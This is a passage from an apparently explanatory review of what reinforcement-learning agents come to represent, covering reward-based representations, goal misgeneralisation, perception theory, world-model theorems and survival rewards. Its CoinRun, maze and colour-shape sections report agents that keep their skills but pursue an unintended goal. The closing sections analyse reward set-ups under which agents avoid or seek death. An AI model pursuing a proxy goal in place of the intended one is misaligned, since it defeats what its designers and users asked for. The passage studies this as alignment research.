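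Hlynsson and Wiskott applied the idea to images. They trained a network to predict reward from random play, then used its representation as the input to agents learning single-goal tasks. This representation and extra rewards based on the network's predictions together improved PPO's results.

Bisimulation is a related standard that also requires keeping the information needed to predict rewards under any sequence of actions. Freed, Singh and colleagues (2026) used it in their method VIBES, presented in *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation*. The encoder's output has to predict the reward, and also the next output as accurately as the full history would allow. A second network, which takes the full history as input, checks for any shortfall. Neither requirement penalises surplus information, but a bottleneck creates pressure to discard it. The representation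 has a fixed length and includes a fixed amount of noise, which limits how much it can hold.

The researchers tested VIBES on simulated robots with videos playing behind them and with changing colours and camera angles. Its average return was 701, compared with 277 for DreamerV3, an agent that learns partly by reconstructing images. When they gave the VIBES architecture a reconstruction objective instead, the return was 417, so the objective accounted for much of the difference. In a task where an arm has to reach a randomly placed target, VIBES had a return of 930 and the reconstruction version 360. The agent can't move the target, but the reward depends on where it is, so an encoder that has to predict reward must keep information about the target's position.

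In a second test, a robot arm lifted a cube in front of one of 88 indoor scenes. For each frame, Freed and colleagues found the five frames from other episodes with the most similar representations. With VIBES, 8.0% of these came from the same scene, compared with 40.9% for DreamerV3 and about 1.1% expected by chance. VIBES had therefore discarded most of the background.

DreamerV3 performed about as well as VIBES on this task, with a return of 607 against 562, and the difference was not statistically significant. DreamerV3 had about three times as many parameters, so it may have had enough capacity to represent both the background and the cube. Freed and colleagues note a drawback of VIBES, which is that it keeps only what matters for one reward function, so an agent given a different reward may have to learn its representation again.

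## Which goal does a reward-trained agent come to represent?

An agent can track everything its reward depends on and still pursue the wrong thing in a new situation. Reward measures how well an action turned out, but not which feature of the outcome earned the reward. If two features always occurred together in training, either one could explain every reward the agent received.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) formally defines two objectives as ambiguous on a set of training situations if the same policies are optimal for both in every one of them. It proves that if two such objectives diverge sharply in some other situation, a capable agent exists that is optimal throughout training but does very badly by the intended objective afterwards. The proof doesn't show how likely training is to produce that agent, which depends on the network and how it learns.

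### Two features that always occur together

Suppose an agent earns 1 for touching a red square, and no other object appears in training. It estimates an object's value as

V = w₁ × red + w₂ × square

where each feature is 1 if present and 0 if absent. Training corrects the weights until w₁ + w₂ = 1, and infinitely many pairs of weights satisfy that. If both weights start at zero and "square" learns three times as fast as "red", they end at 0.25 for red and 0.75 for square. Given a choice between a red circle and a blue square, the agent then picks the blue square. If the two learn equally fast but an earlier task left the weight for red at 0.4, the remaining 0.6 is split equally. The weights end at 0.7 and 0.3, and the agent picks the red circle.

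Both agents behave identically in training. Adding a red circle worth nothing to the training examples would distinguish them, because it would force the weight for red to zero and leave square with the full value of 1.

### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, first demonstrated this in deep reinforcement learning. In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. The researchers trained it on 100,000 generated levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they then placed the coin at random, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level. They call it goal misgeneralisation when an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. An agent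 that got stuck or died would show a failure of capability instead.

The agent learned to handle new obstacles from the 100,000 training levels, but the coin was at the end of every level. Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original result and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level later collected coins placed anywhere in the level.

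"Run to the end" only roughly describes what the agent learned. Langosco and colleagues trained it with PPO, so they could compare its policy with its value estimate. Across 950 images, the value estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin had no discernible effect on it. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the estimated value peaked just before the wall, but the agent walked through the wall in all 114 cases where it got that far. The policy matched the goal of moving right and the value estimate matched being at the wall, although the two shared an encoder.

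In another test, an agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, which looks like a preference for colour over shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents in a simpler version of the maze and found that much of this apparent preference came from which colour channel an agent happened to rely on. The network receives each image as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow appears in both red and green, so an agent can find a yellow line through either channel. When the choice was between a yellow gem and a green line, some agents preferred the gem and others the line, although their training differed only in the random seed. On a black background, an agent's preference between green and red lines explained 56%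 of the variance in its preference between the yellow gem and the red line.

### Editing the location of the cheese

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, examined the internals of one of Langosco's agents. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right 5×5 region of the maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes went towards the top-right corner. Three distances, including the distance from the cheese to the fork between the two routes, predicted the agent's choice with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". The agent was more likely to go to the cheese when the cheese was close, so a single fixed goal doesn't describe its behaviour well.

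Halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels tracked the cheese. Each channel is a 16×16 grid of activity that roughly corresponds to the maze. The researchers replaced the activity in these channels with activity recorded in other mazes. The agent's most likely action at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. Raising one of the 32,768 activations at this layer often sent the agent towards the corresponding part of the maze.

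The edits only partly controlled the agent. Moving the real cheese redirected it more reliably than any edit did, so other parts of the network must also carry information about the cheese's location.

### How earlier training shapes later goals

Something similar to the weight left over from an earlier task in the red-square example occurs in real networks. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents in one or two stages to reach a coloured shape in a maze. Some agents, for example, learned to reach a blue diamond and then a red cross. The basic set contained 108 agents, and another 190 were trained with irrelevant objects present. They tested every agent on 276 pairs of objects, in 100 mazes per pair, and recorded which object it reached first.

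The choices were fairly consistent, although nothing in training required that. For each agent, the researchers fitted a score to each object and predicted the choice between two objects from the difference in their scores. These predictions were correct for 89.7% of the pairs left out of the fitting.

Shape generally influenced the choices more than colour did. Crosses had the strongest effect, and black, which was also the colour of the walls, had the weakest. Early goals also persisted. The agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds. When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for that feature and taught it less about the new one. An agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross valued red more than before, but valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross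 did.

The preference for shape seems to conflict with the yellow gem result, but the two studies used different networks, images and colours. All three probably affect which feature dominates.

### Latent policy gradients

Brown and Young predict these preferences with a method they call latent policy gradients. It simulates training with ten adjustable numbers, w, in place of the agent's 4.8 million parameters. An object with features φ has the value

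v = φ · Sw

where the matrix S determines how strongly training on each feature affects the value of that feature and of others. The method then proceeds as follows:

1. It computes the probability that the agent reaches the training goal instead of nothing, p = eᵛ / (1 + eᵛ).
2. It adjusts w in 100 small steps to increase p + τh(p). The entropy h(p) is largest when p = 0.5, so the second term keeps the simulated agent from becoming perfectly reliable.
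3. If there is a second stage, it repeats the process with the new goal, starting from the w that the first stage produced.
4. It predicts that, in a test with objects a and b, the agent reaches a first with probability eᵛᵃ / (1 + eᵛᵃ + eᵛᵇ).

An outer loop compares these predictions with the real agents' choices and adjusts S, τ and the starting value of w. All 298 agents share the same 57 fitted numbers.

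When training includes no irrelevant object, each stage pushes the goal's value towards 1/τ, which is 1.43 for the fitted τ. The goal's features divide whatever increase is still needed in proportion to their strength. The fitted strengths are 4.52 for red, 3.50 for diamond and 8.88 for cross. Ignoring the smaller effects between features and starting from zero gives these values:

| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
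|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.02 | 0.63 | 0.41 |
| Red cross | 0.48 | 0 | 0.95 |

After the first stage, red already accounts for more than half of the red cross's target value. Only about 0.6 remains to be learned, and a third of that goes to red. The value of diamonds doesn't change, because no diamond appears in the second stage. The calculation reproduces the persistence, the strengthening of the shared feature and the weak learning of the new one.

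The full model picked the agent's preferred object in 87.7% of pairs where the preference was clear, and in 79.0% when episodes in which the agent reached neither object were excluded. It did almost as well on agents it had not been fitted to, and a model fitted only to single-stage agents predicted two-stage agents far better than chance. A version that left out the first stage scored 77.3%, so that stage clearly matters. Accuracy was 87.1% without information about the order of the stages, so either the order has a small effect overall or the model captures it poorly.

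Each training sequence produced only one agent. Since Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that the seed alone can reverse a preference, the averages over many agents are more reliable than any comparison between two of them. The method also does not measure the network's activity. Its ten numbers summarise the agent's behaviour, and the agent may not represent them anywhere.

### What a probe for a goal may find

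A CoinRun agent's goal is the same in every episode, so a probe has no variation to learn from. The goal may exist only in the weights, as a tendency to move right. Agents that receive a different goal in each episode are easier to study.

*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) trained such agents in XLand, a three-dimensional world with many different games. Each agent saw an image of its surroundings and a description of its goal, made up of one or more options, each with its own conditions. The researchers clustered patterns of the agent's activity without using labels. They counted a property as represented if the clusters identified it with at least 80% balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on states with and without the property.

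The activity indicated whether the agent was in a rewarding state, although the agent never received the reward as an input. It must therefore have compared what it saw with its goal. None of the parts examined represented the conditions for all the options at once, which suggests that the agent tracked mainly the option it was pursuing. Reward may not be the only source of this ability, because the architecture also included a component that predicted which conditions held.

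Such a probe could be detecting any of three things. The first is the goal given in the input. Changing that goal tests whether the agent uses it. In XLand, when the goal switched partway through 500 tasks, the agent scored almost as well as one whose memory was reset at the switch. Its behaviour therefore followed the current goal.

A probe may also find an estimate of value. A rewarding state usually has a high value, so the XLand result doesn't separate the two. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2026) found a clearer case. Before a model began to answer a maths problem, the activity of less than 1% of the neurons in a layer predicted moderately well whether it would succeed. Switching off the top 1% in one of four early layers reduced accuracy from 75.2% to an average of 20.3%, while switching off random neurons barely changed it. Xu and colleagues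 call this evidence preliminary, partly because the chosen neurons may overlap with those that have unusually large activity. Even if the evidence holds up, an estimate of the chance of success doesn't specify what counts as success. A value estimate can also mislead about behaviour, as when the CoinRun agent walked away from the place it valued most.

The third possibility is a target that the agent plans towards. The best evidence for internal plans comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which an agent pushes boxes onto target squares. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a recurrent agent that learned from reward without a built-in model of the game. They required three kinds of evidence for a plan:

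- Probes could decode the agent's future moves and the directions in which it would push boxes.
- The decoded plan improved when the agent had extra time to compute before acting.
- Editing the plan changed what the agent did.

The last test used levels with a short and a long route, and the agent's internal activity was edited to favour the long one. At the most effective layer, the agent solved the level by the long route in 98.8% of cases for edits to its own planned path and 80.6% for edits to a box's. Random edits succeeded in 27.8% and 4.1% of cases, respectively. The boxes still reached their targets, so the edits had changed the plan but not the goal.

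Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that a similar network stores plans and target locations largely in different channels. Erasing the memory in 59 channels that stored future moves cut the share of solved levels by 57.6%. Erasing the memory in the other 37 channels, some of which mark the targets, cut that share by 10.5%. The network can read target locations again from the next image, so the smaller drop doesn't show that they are unimportant. The network uses them to construct the plan, building paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.

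### Telling goal, value and plan apart

The three usually change together, so a probe fitted to ordinary episodes can confuse them. Suppose an agent's instructions are to reach a red ball, and two red balls are equally close. Changing one thing at a time should affect the three differently:

| Change | Goal in the input | Value estimate | Planned target |
|---|---|---|---|
| New instructions name a blue ball that is equally easy to reach | changes | stays the same | changes |
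| The floor becomes slippery, so every route is more likely to fail | stays the same | falls | stays the same |
| The agent switches from one red ball to the other | stays the same | stays the same | changes |

Editing the activity would then test whether the agent uses what the probe found. Changing the represented goal should redirect the agent to a different kind of object in any layout, while changing the represented target should send it to a particular place.

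By this standard, the cheese channels could represent either a planned target or the perceived location of the cheese. Editing them redirected the agent, which would happen in either case. The agent sometimes ignored the edited location, as it sometimes ignored real cheese, and this fits a perceived location better. A maze with two pieces of cheese would be a better test, since channels that represent a planned target should mark only the piece the agent is heading for.

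Behaviour alone can leave similar doubts. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave the language model GPT-OSS-20B text descriptions of grids and asked it to reach a goal square. Some grids contained a key but no door. The model picked up the useless key in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its suboptimal moves went towards the key. It may have treated the key as a goal, wrongly expected to need it, or navigated badly. Probes on the same model recovered a coarse map, including the positions of the model and the goal, and several of its planned moves. If a decoded plan led to the key, bad navigation would be less likely, but separating the other two explanations would also require evidence about whether the model represented a door.

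## Do many goals force an agent to model the world accurately?

An agent trained for a single goal, as the CoinRun agents were, can ignore much of its world, but the more goals an agent has, the less it can safely ignore. Psychologists have argued over how much this pressure has shaped the evolution of perception. Computer scientists have since proved that an agent competent at enough goals must contain information about how its environment behaves.

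### When seeing payoffs beats seeing quantities

Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022), in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*, describe a frog whose eggs hatch best in moderately salty water. Suppose the frog has eleven pools, numbered from freshest to saltiest, and its payoffs for laying eggs in them follow a list from their paper:

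0, 2, 10, 15, 19, 20, 19, 15, 10, 2, 0

The frog sees every pool as either red or green. If its perception follows the quantity of salt, pools 1 to 3 look red and the saltier ones look green. If its perception follows payoff, pools 4 to 8 look green and the pools at both ends look red. The frog knows the average payoff of each colour, so when it comes across two random pools, it picks the one with the better colour, or guesses if the colours match. Seeing payoff earns it 13.9 on average, while seeing quantity earns it 12.0, the most it can earn with a single dividing line between the colours. Both systems use two colours, so neither has an advantage in complexity.

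The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman and colleagues based their "interface theory of perception" on cases like this. They compare perception to a computer desktop, where an icon helps the user act without resembling the file it stands for. In their simulations with one payoff function, accurate perception almost always died out.

### The "Fitness Beats Truth" theorem

In *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, Prakash, Stephens and colleagues turned the argument into a theorem about two strategies. Both start from the same percept and use Bayes' rule to work out how likely each state of the world is. The Truth strategy picks the most likely state and looks up its fitness. The Fitness-only strategy averages fitness over all states, weighted by their probabilities.

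In their numerical example, an organism chooses between two percepts, A and B, each of which could come from any of three foods:

| Food | Fitness | Probability given A | Probability given B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 1/13 | 3/15 |
| 2 | 4 | 9/13 | 3/15 |
| 3 | 3 | 3/13 | 9/15 |

Truth takes A to be food 2 and B to be food 3, so it chooses A. A's expected fitness is (20 + 36 + 9)/13 = 5, and B's is (60 + 12 + 27)/15 = 6.6. Fitness-only therefore chooses B and does better.

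The theorem concerns how often this happens. If an organism has |X| possible percepts, then over all possible fitness functions and prior probabilities, Fitness-only strictly dominates Truth with a probability of at least

(|X| − 3) / (|X| − 1).

Strict domination means that Fitness-only eventually takes over a very large population. The bound is 1/3 for four percepts and 0.98 for 101.

The proof assumes that both strategies share a fixed perceptual map, know the prior and the fitness function, and prefer the same percept no more often than a simple count of pairings would give. Prakash and colleagues justify the last assumption by letting fitness vary arbitrarily, even with sudden jumps between neighbouring states. If similar states had similar payoffs, the payoff of the most likely state would be a better guide to the average payoff, and the strategies would agree more often.

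A larger problem is that both strategies in the theorem, Truth and Fitness-only, calculate the probability of every state of the world, which is a belief state. Truth loses because it discards all but one state before it considers fitness. The theorem is therefore a good argument against acting on a single best guess, but it doesn't show that an organism benefits from tracking the world less accurately. The published version, *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (2020), makes the result conditional on the assumption that perception involves inferring states of the objective world.

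In a companion argument about what percepts preserve, Prakash, Fields and colleagues (2020) ask in *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness* whether the structures in experience, such as orders and symmetries, also exist in the world. According to Dalla Riva, in *Between Interface and Truth*, they proved that a single payoff function almost never preserves such structures when there are many states. For example, if every ranking of eleven pools by payoff were equally likely, payoffs would rise or fall steadily with salinity only about once in 20 million cases. This calculation, too, treats the payoffs of neighbouring pools as unrelated.

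### Objections and replies

One objection to interface theory is that it confuses perception with behaviour. A frog could see salinity accurately and still prefer moderately salty pools. Hoffman, Singh and Prakash reply in *Exploring the interface theory of perception* that their games isolate the effect of perception by assuming the best possible action for each percept. In other simulations, they let perception and action evolve together, and no accurate perceptual system survived to the last generation. This answers the objection, but an organism with few percepts and one payoff function gains little from keeping perception and behaviour separate.

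The separation matters more when needs change within a lifetime. Dalla Riva recounts a critic's argument from homeostasis (the regulation of the body's internal conditions) that an animal can't tell whether to seek or avoid salt if it perceives only that its salt level is bad. A related objection is that payoffs may change from day to day. Singh and Prakash reply that accurate strategies don't necessarily adapt faster than interface strategies. Prakash and colleagues add that their theorem applies to whatever fitness function holds at each moment.

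But adapting at once requires information about the world. Suppose food 1 in the example spoils and its fitness falls from 20 to 0. The expected fitness of A drops to 3.5 and that of B to 2.6, so A becomes the better choice. An organism that still has the probabilities of the three foods can work this out immediately, but one that has stored only the old values, 5 and 6.6, will keep choosing B until it learns the new values from experience.

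Critics also argued that one perceptual system has to serve many purposes. Singh and Prakash accept this, and suggest that evolution compromises by building several representations, each serving a group of similar fitness functions. They think these representations are broadly useful because they are tuned to many fitness functions rather than to truth. Hoffman and Singh had written in 2012 that they saw no principled reason why more fitness functions should make perception accurate, but they left the question open pending detailed modelling.

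### Adding more payoffs

Berke and colleagues give the frog a second purpose by supposing that it also eats fly larvae, which are most nutritious in fresh water. Let the payoff for feeding be 20 in the freshest pool and fall by 2 with each less fresh pool. The frog knows whether it is feeding or laying eggs, but it sees the same colours in both cases.

| Pools that look red | Laying eggs | Feeding | Average |
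|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 and 9–11 | 13.9 | 10.0 | 11.9 |
| 1–3 | 12.0 | 12.4 | 12.2 |
| 1–3 and 11 | 13.1 | 11.4 | 12.2 |

The colours that work best for laying eggs are useless for feeding, because red and green pools have the same average feeding payoff. A single dividing line between red and green does better across both tasks. But a system that also shows the saltiest pool as red does just as well, so serving two purposes doesn't necessarily force perception to preserve the exact order of the pools.

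Berke and colleagues ran this kind of contest as an evolutionary simulation. Each of 1,000 agents had a fixed rule for seeing eleven quantities of a resource as red or green. In each of 100 rounds, agents chose among two to eleven options under a known payoff function. Agents that earned more left more offspring, and each colour in an offspring's rule had a 0.1% chance of flipping. The researchers counted a rule as accurate if a single cutoff separated the red quantities from the green ones. Only about 1% of possible rules meet this standard.

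After 1,500 generations, an accurate rule was the most common one in 8% of simulations with a single payoff function. This share rose to 12% with five payoff functions, more than half with 200, and 97% with 2,000. With 2,000 functions, the most common inaccurate rules had one wrong colour at the end of the range, like the third row of the frog's table.

The variety of payoff functions mattered as well as their number. In simulations with only two, accurate rules won 10% of the time when the functions were almost identical, 91% when they overlapped by about half, and 100% when they overlapped by about a tenth. These percentages aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones, because the researchers used flatter payoff functions in these simulations.

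The result depends on perception staying fixed when the goal changes. Psychologists dispute whether human perception does, and Berke and colleagues present their argument as conditional on it. The result also depends on similar quantities having similar payoffs, since otherwise the order of the quantities would be useless. The standard for accuracy is modest too, because an agent that sees only "less" and "more" knows very little about a resource. These simulations fall well short of showing that humans perceive the world as it is.

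Dalla Riva proves a more precise version. For two states w and w′, let

σ²(w, w′) = E[(f(w) − f(w′))²],

where the average is over the payoff functions f that the organism faces, weighted by how often each one matters. A fixed perceptual system allows perfect estimates of every payoff exactly when it merges only states with σ² = 0. Pools 3 and 9 both pay 10 for eggs, so a frog that only lays eggs can merge them. For feeding they pay 16 and 4. If both purposes matter equally, σ² = ½ × 0 + ½ × 12² = 72, and merging them now has a cost. Laying eggs alone requires six classes of pool, while both purposes together require all eleven.

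Adding a purpose never reduces the number of classes. This fits both sides of the debate, because a single payoff function favours an interface, while a varied set of them favours accuracy about whatever those payoffs depend on. When there are fewer percepts than classes, as with the frog's two colours, the best system keeps the distinctions that most reduce the weighted error. Like the classes for action values, Dalla Riva's classes can be finer than an agent needs to choose well.

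### What makes an agent general?

The goals so far have concerned single states, but a goal can also require a sequence of events. Success then depends on how the environment responds to actions. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that an agent good at enough such goals must have learned how the environment responds to its actions.

The environment has a finite set of states and at least two actions, and the agent sees the current state. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. These probabilities never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent receives a goal as input, such as "reach the workshop, then press the button". Goals can be chained in sequence or joined by "or", and a goal's depth n is the number of subgoals in its longest chain.

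A general agent, in their sense, satisfies a regret bound for every goal ψ of depth n or less:

P(agent achieves ψ) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(best possible agent achieves ψ)

The failure rate δ measures the shortfall relative to the best agent. If the best agent can achieve a goal 80% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 must achieve it at least 72% of the time. The definition applies regardless of how the agent was trained or how its network is built.

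### How a choice reveals a probability

Suppose that pulling a sticky lever opens a door 30% of the time. The agent receives an either-or goal about its next ten pulls. If its first action is to go left, it succeeds if at most k pulls open the door. If it goes right, it succeeds if more than k do. The first action is effectively a bet, and the probabilities follow from the binomial distribution:

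| k | At most k pulls work | More than k work | Better first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | right |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | right |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | left |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | left |

An observer who doesn't know the lever's reliability can present these goals one by one and watch the agent's first action. The best agent switches from right to left at k = 3, so the observer can infer that each pull works with a probability between about 0.26 and 0.36. A less competent agent reveals this probability less precisely. An agent with δ = 0.4 could also go left at k = 2, because 0.38 is more than 60% of 0.62.

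Richens and colleagues prove that the same procedure works for every transition in the environment. If p is the true probability of a transition, the error in the estimate is at most

√[2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

Ten pulls correspond to a depth of 21, since each pull adds two subgoals and the first action adds one. For the lever, the bound is:

| Depth of goals | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
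| 21 | 0.153 | 0.458 |
| 201 | 0.048 | 0.145 |
| 2,001 | 0.015 | 0.046 |

An agent that reaches only a tenth of the best possible success rate must still contain an accurate model if it can do so on very long goals. The bound on the model's error is much weaker for rare events. If a transition has a probability of 0.001, the error at depth 21 and δ = 0.1 can be about ten times that probability, so the agent might treat the event as impossible.

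The theorem does not extend to short-sighted agents, whose goals must be achieved immediately after one action. Richens and colleagues prove that no useful bound on any transition probability can be inferred from the choices of such an agent, even an optimal one. If the agent prefers pulling a lever to pushing it, we can infer that pulling is at least as likely to work, but not whether the two probabilities are 90% and 80% or 2% and 1%. The either-or goals avoid this problem because the agent chooses a bet with its first action and settles it with later ones.

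Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent they trained failed completely on some goals, so the theorem's guarantee applied to none of them. The average error of the recovered model still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as agents learned to handle deeper goals, so good average performance was enough for the procedure to work in this small environment.

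### Randomness and hidden states

The original proof assumes that the agent always responds the same way to the same situation. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to agents that act randomly, provided δ is below ½. This limit is needed because an agent that tosses a coin to choose between the lever bets succeeds half of the time whatever the lever does. It therefore always achieves at least half of the best success rate, even though its choices reveal nothing about the lever.

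Cifuentes also finds simpler goals that reveal more. An optimal agent with the 30% lever would rather bet on three failures in a row (probability 0.343) than on one success (0.3), but would choose one success over four failures in a row (0.240). These two choices place the lever's reliability between 0.28 and 0.32, a narrower range than the ten-pull bets gave.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) limits an agent's average regret instead of requiring competence on every goal. At k = 2, a wrong bet lowers the chance of success from 0.62 to 0.38, a relative loss of 38%. An agent with 5% regret on that goal can therefore bet wrongly at most 13% of the time (0.05/0.38). The same regret allows fewer wrong bets when the two options differ more in their chance of success.

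The results for hidden states seem to conflict because they involve different goals. Cifuentes proves that the transition probabilities remain recoverable when the agent can't see the state, even if every state looks the same. Nayebi argues that low regret doesn't generally reveal the hidden dynamics, because different dynamics can produce identical observations. In Cifuentes's proof, the goals refer to the true states, so the agent has to know the relevant probabilities to place its first bet. After that it can move at random, and it may achieve the goal without knowing that it has. Cifuentes notes that if the goals referred only to observations, an optimal agent might not need to know the underlying world.

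Nayebi's tests do refer to observations, and they constrain the agent's memory instead. The rustling bush from the section on prediction illustrates this. The probability that the next sound is a rustle is 55% after three rustles and a silence, but 28% after four silences. Both histories end in silence, yet the better bet differs. An agent with low enough regret on such bets must remember something that distinguishes the two histories. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) also focuses on memory, for agents that observe only their own trajectory and aren't told which environment they are in.

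### What the theorem leaves open

These proofs depend heavily on the range of goals an agent could receive. In the sixteen-state world, an agent that only collects food can ignore the flickering light. But a general agent might receive the goal of going left if the light is on at the next step and right if it is off. It could receive a similar goal for any pair of states, so it must be able to distinguish all sixteen. Agents trained on a few ordinary tasks don't have to distinguish every state.

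The proof does not need the full set of goals. Richens and colleagues estimate a transition using only n either-or goals, but the agent must be competent at those particular goals. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) starts from the observation that general agents are not equally good at everything, and gives a separate guarantee for each transition. An agent could then model the lever accurately and the stairs poorly.

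An agent can meet the regret bound without containing a model that a probe could find. Its policy for the lever could be a table with one entry for each value of k, listing "right" up to 2 and "left" from 3 onwards. An observer could recover the lever's approximate reliability from the table, although no entry contains that number and the agent never calculates it. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they prove only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses one to plan. A real network has too few parameters to list every possible goal, which makes an internal model shared across goals more plausible, but the theorem doesn't establish that one exists.

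An agent that has learned the transition probabilities but plans badly may also violate the regret bound, and the procedure may then fail to recover them from its policy where a probe would succeed. The probabilities generally don't determine which of two simultaneous features causes the other. A related theorem on robustness to changed environments addresses that question.

The requirement that an agent can reach every state from every other also rules out death, since a dead agent can't return to an earlier state. An agent that could die might get only one chance to learn that a transition is fatal. The theorem therefore doesn't cover agents whose main task is to stay alive.

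## What do agents represent when they must stay alive?

An agent that can die must avoid fatal mistakes without having made them first. Researchers also need a quantity for training or selection to increase, so they either reward the agent for keeping its body in good condition, maximise its probability of survival, or let deaths remove agents from a population.

### Rewarding a balanced body

Animals keep variables such as temperature and blood sugar near an ideal level, the set point. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, build a reward from this fact. They define the drive D as the distance between the internal state H and its set point:

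D(H) = (Σᵢ |hᵢ\* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

Here hᵢ is the level of internal variable i, hᵢ\* is its set point, and n and m control the curvature. If an outcome changes the internal state by K, the reward is the resulting fall in drive:

r = D(H) − D(H + K)

Suppose energy is the only variable, its set point is 10, and a meal adds 2. With n = 4 and m = 2, the drive is the squared distance from the set point.

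| Energy before the meal | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 36 | 16 | 20 |
| 8 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 10 | 0 | 4 | −4 |

The same meal gives the hungrier agent five times as much reward, and it gives an agent that is already full a negative reward. Hunger increases the reward only if n is larger than m. If they were equal, the meal would give a reward of 2 at either level of hunger. Other needs also affect the reward. If the agent with an energy of 4 is also 6 units short of water, the meal lowers the drive only from 50.9 to 39.4, a reward of 11.5. A network that estimates value must therefore keep track of hunger and thirst as well as the location of food.

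Keramati and Gutkin prove that maximising this reward also minimises future deviations from the set point, provided the agent discounts the future. In discrete time, the connection takes one line of algebra:

Σ γᵗ(Dₜ − Dₜ₊₁) = D₀ − (1 − γ) Σ γᵗDₜ₊₁

The starting drive D₀ is fixed, so the agent can increase its total reward only by reducing later drives. Without discounting (γ = 1), the intermediate terms cancel and the total depends only on the first and last states. The agent could then nearly starve in between without lowering its total reward.

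Because future deviations count, the agent also benefits from tracking cues that predict them. Keramati and Gutkin simulate an experiment in which animals received ethanol, which lowers body temperature, after a distinctive cue. The drop in temperature faded over eight days. When the cue came without ethanol on the ninth day, the animals' temperature rose above normal. The simulated agent learned the same anticipatory response.

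Agents that must stay alive often receive a measure of their needs as part of their input. In *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues, 2021), the agent receives the difference between each internal variable and its set point, so it has to learn what changes its hunger but doesn't have to work out that it is hungry.

Being able to observe a variable doesn't give an agent a reason to use it. In *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (Yoshida and Man, 2024), one agent had food that it could eat or pass to a partner. Seeing the partner's energy level did not lead it to share. It shared only when Yoshida and Man added the partner's drive, at half weight, to its own. If it could also see the partner's energy level, it passed food more selectively.

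In that experiment, the first agent let its partner starve when they had no shared drive, even though this ended the episode for both. The algebra above may explain why. An agent at its set point has D₀ = 0, so any future is worth zero or less, while an immediate end is worth zero. Homeostatic reward discourages gradual starvation, but it gives a healthy agent no reason to avoid sudden death unless the designer counts death as a large deviation.

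### Maximising the probability of survival

Yoshida (2016), in *On Reward Function for Survival*, starts from survival itself. The probability of surviving a given path is the product of the probabilities of surviving each step. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can maximise with the reward

rₜ = log P(alive at t + 1 | sₜ).

Yoshida tested this in a 3×3 grid with one object that recharges the agent's battery and another that halves its chance of survival. At battery level E, an agent that has not eaten the harmful object survives the next step with probability exp(−(E − 60)²/1000). Its reward is the log of that probability, −(E − 60)²/1000, which penalizes the squared distance from a set point of 60. The set point here comes from the survival curve, although the designer still chose the curve.

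Maximising the average logarithm of the survival probability does not always maximise survival. Suppose one action always leads to a state with a 50% chance of survival, and another leads with equal probability to a state with a 98% chance or one with a 10% chance. The second action gives the better overall chance, 54%, but its average reward is −1.16, compared with −0.69 for the first. Because Yoshida's method maximises only a lower bound on the survival objective, the trained agent would avoid the riskier second action even though it offers a better chance of survival.

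Whether an agent avoids death also depends on the sign of its rewards. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) defines death as the point after which an agent receives no more observations. It proves that, for an agent that maximises expected reward, death is equivalent to entering a permanent state with zero reward. If rewards are never negative and the agent knows its environment, it avoids certain death whenever some other action has positive value. If rewards are always negative, it seeks certain death, because zero is the best total available.

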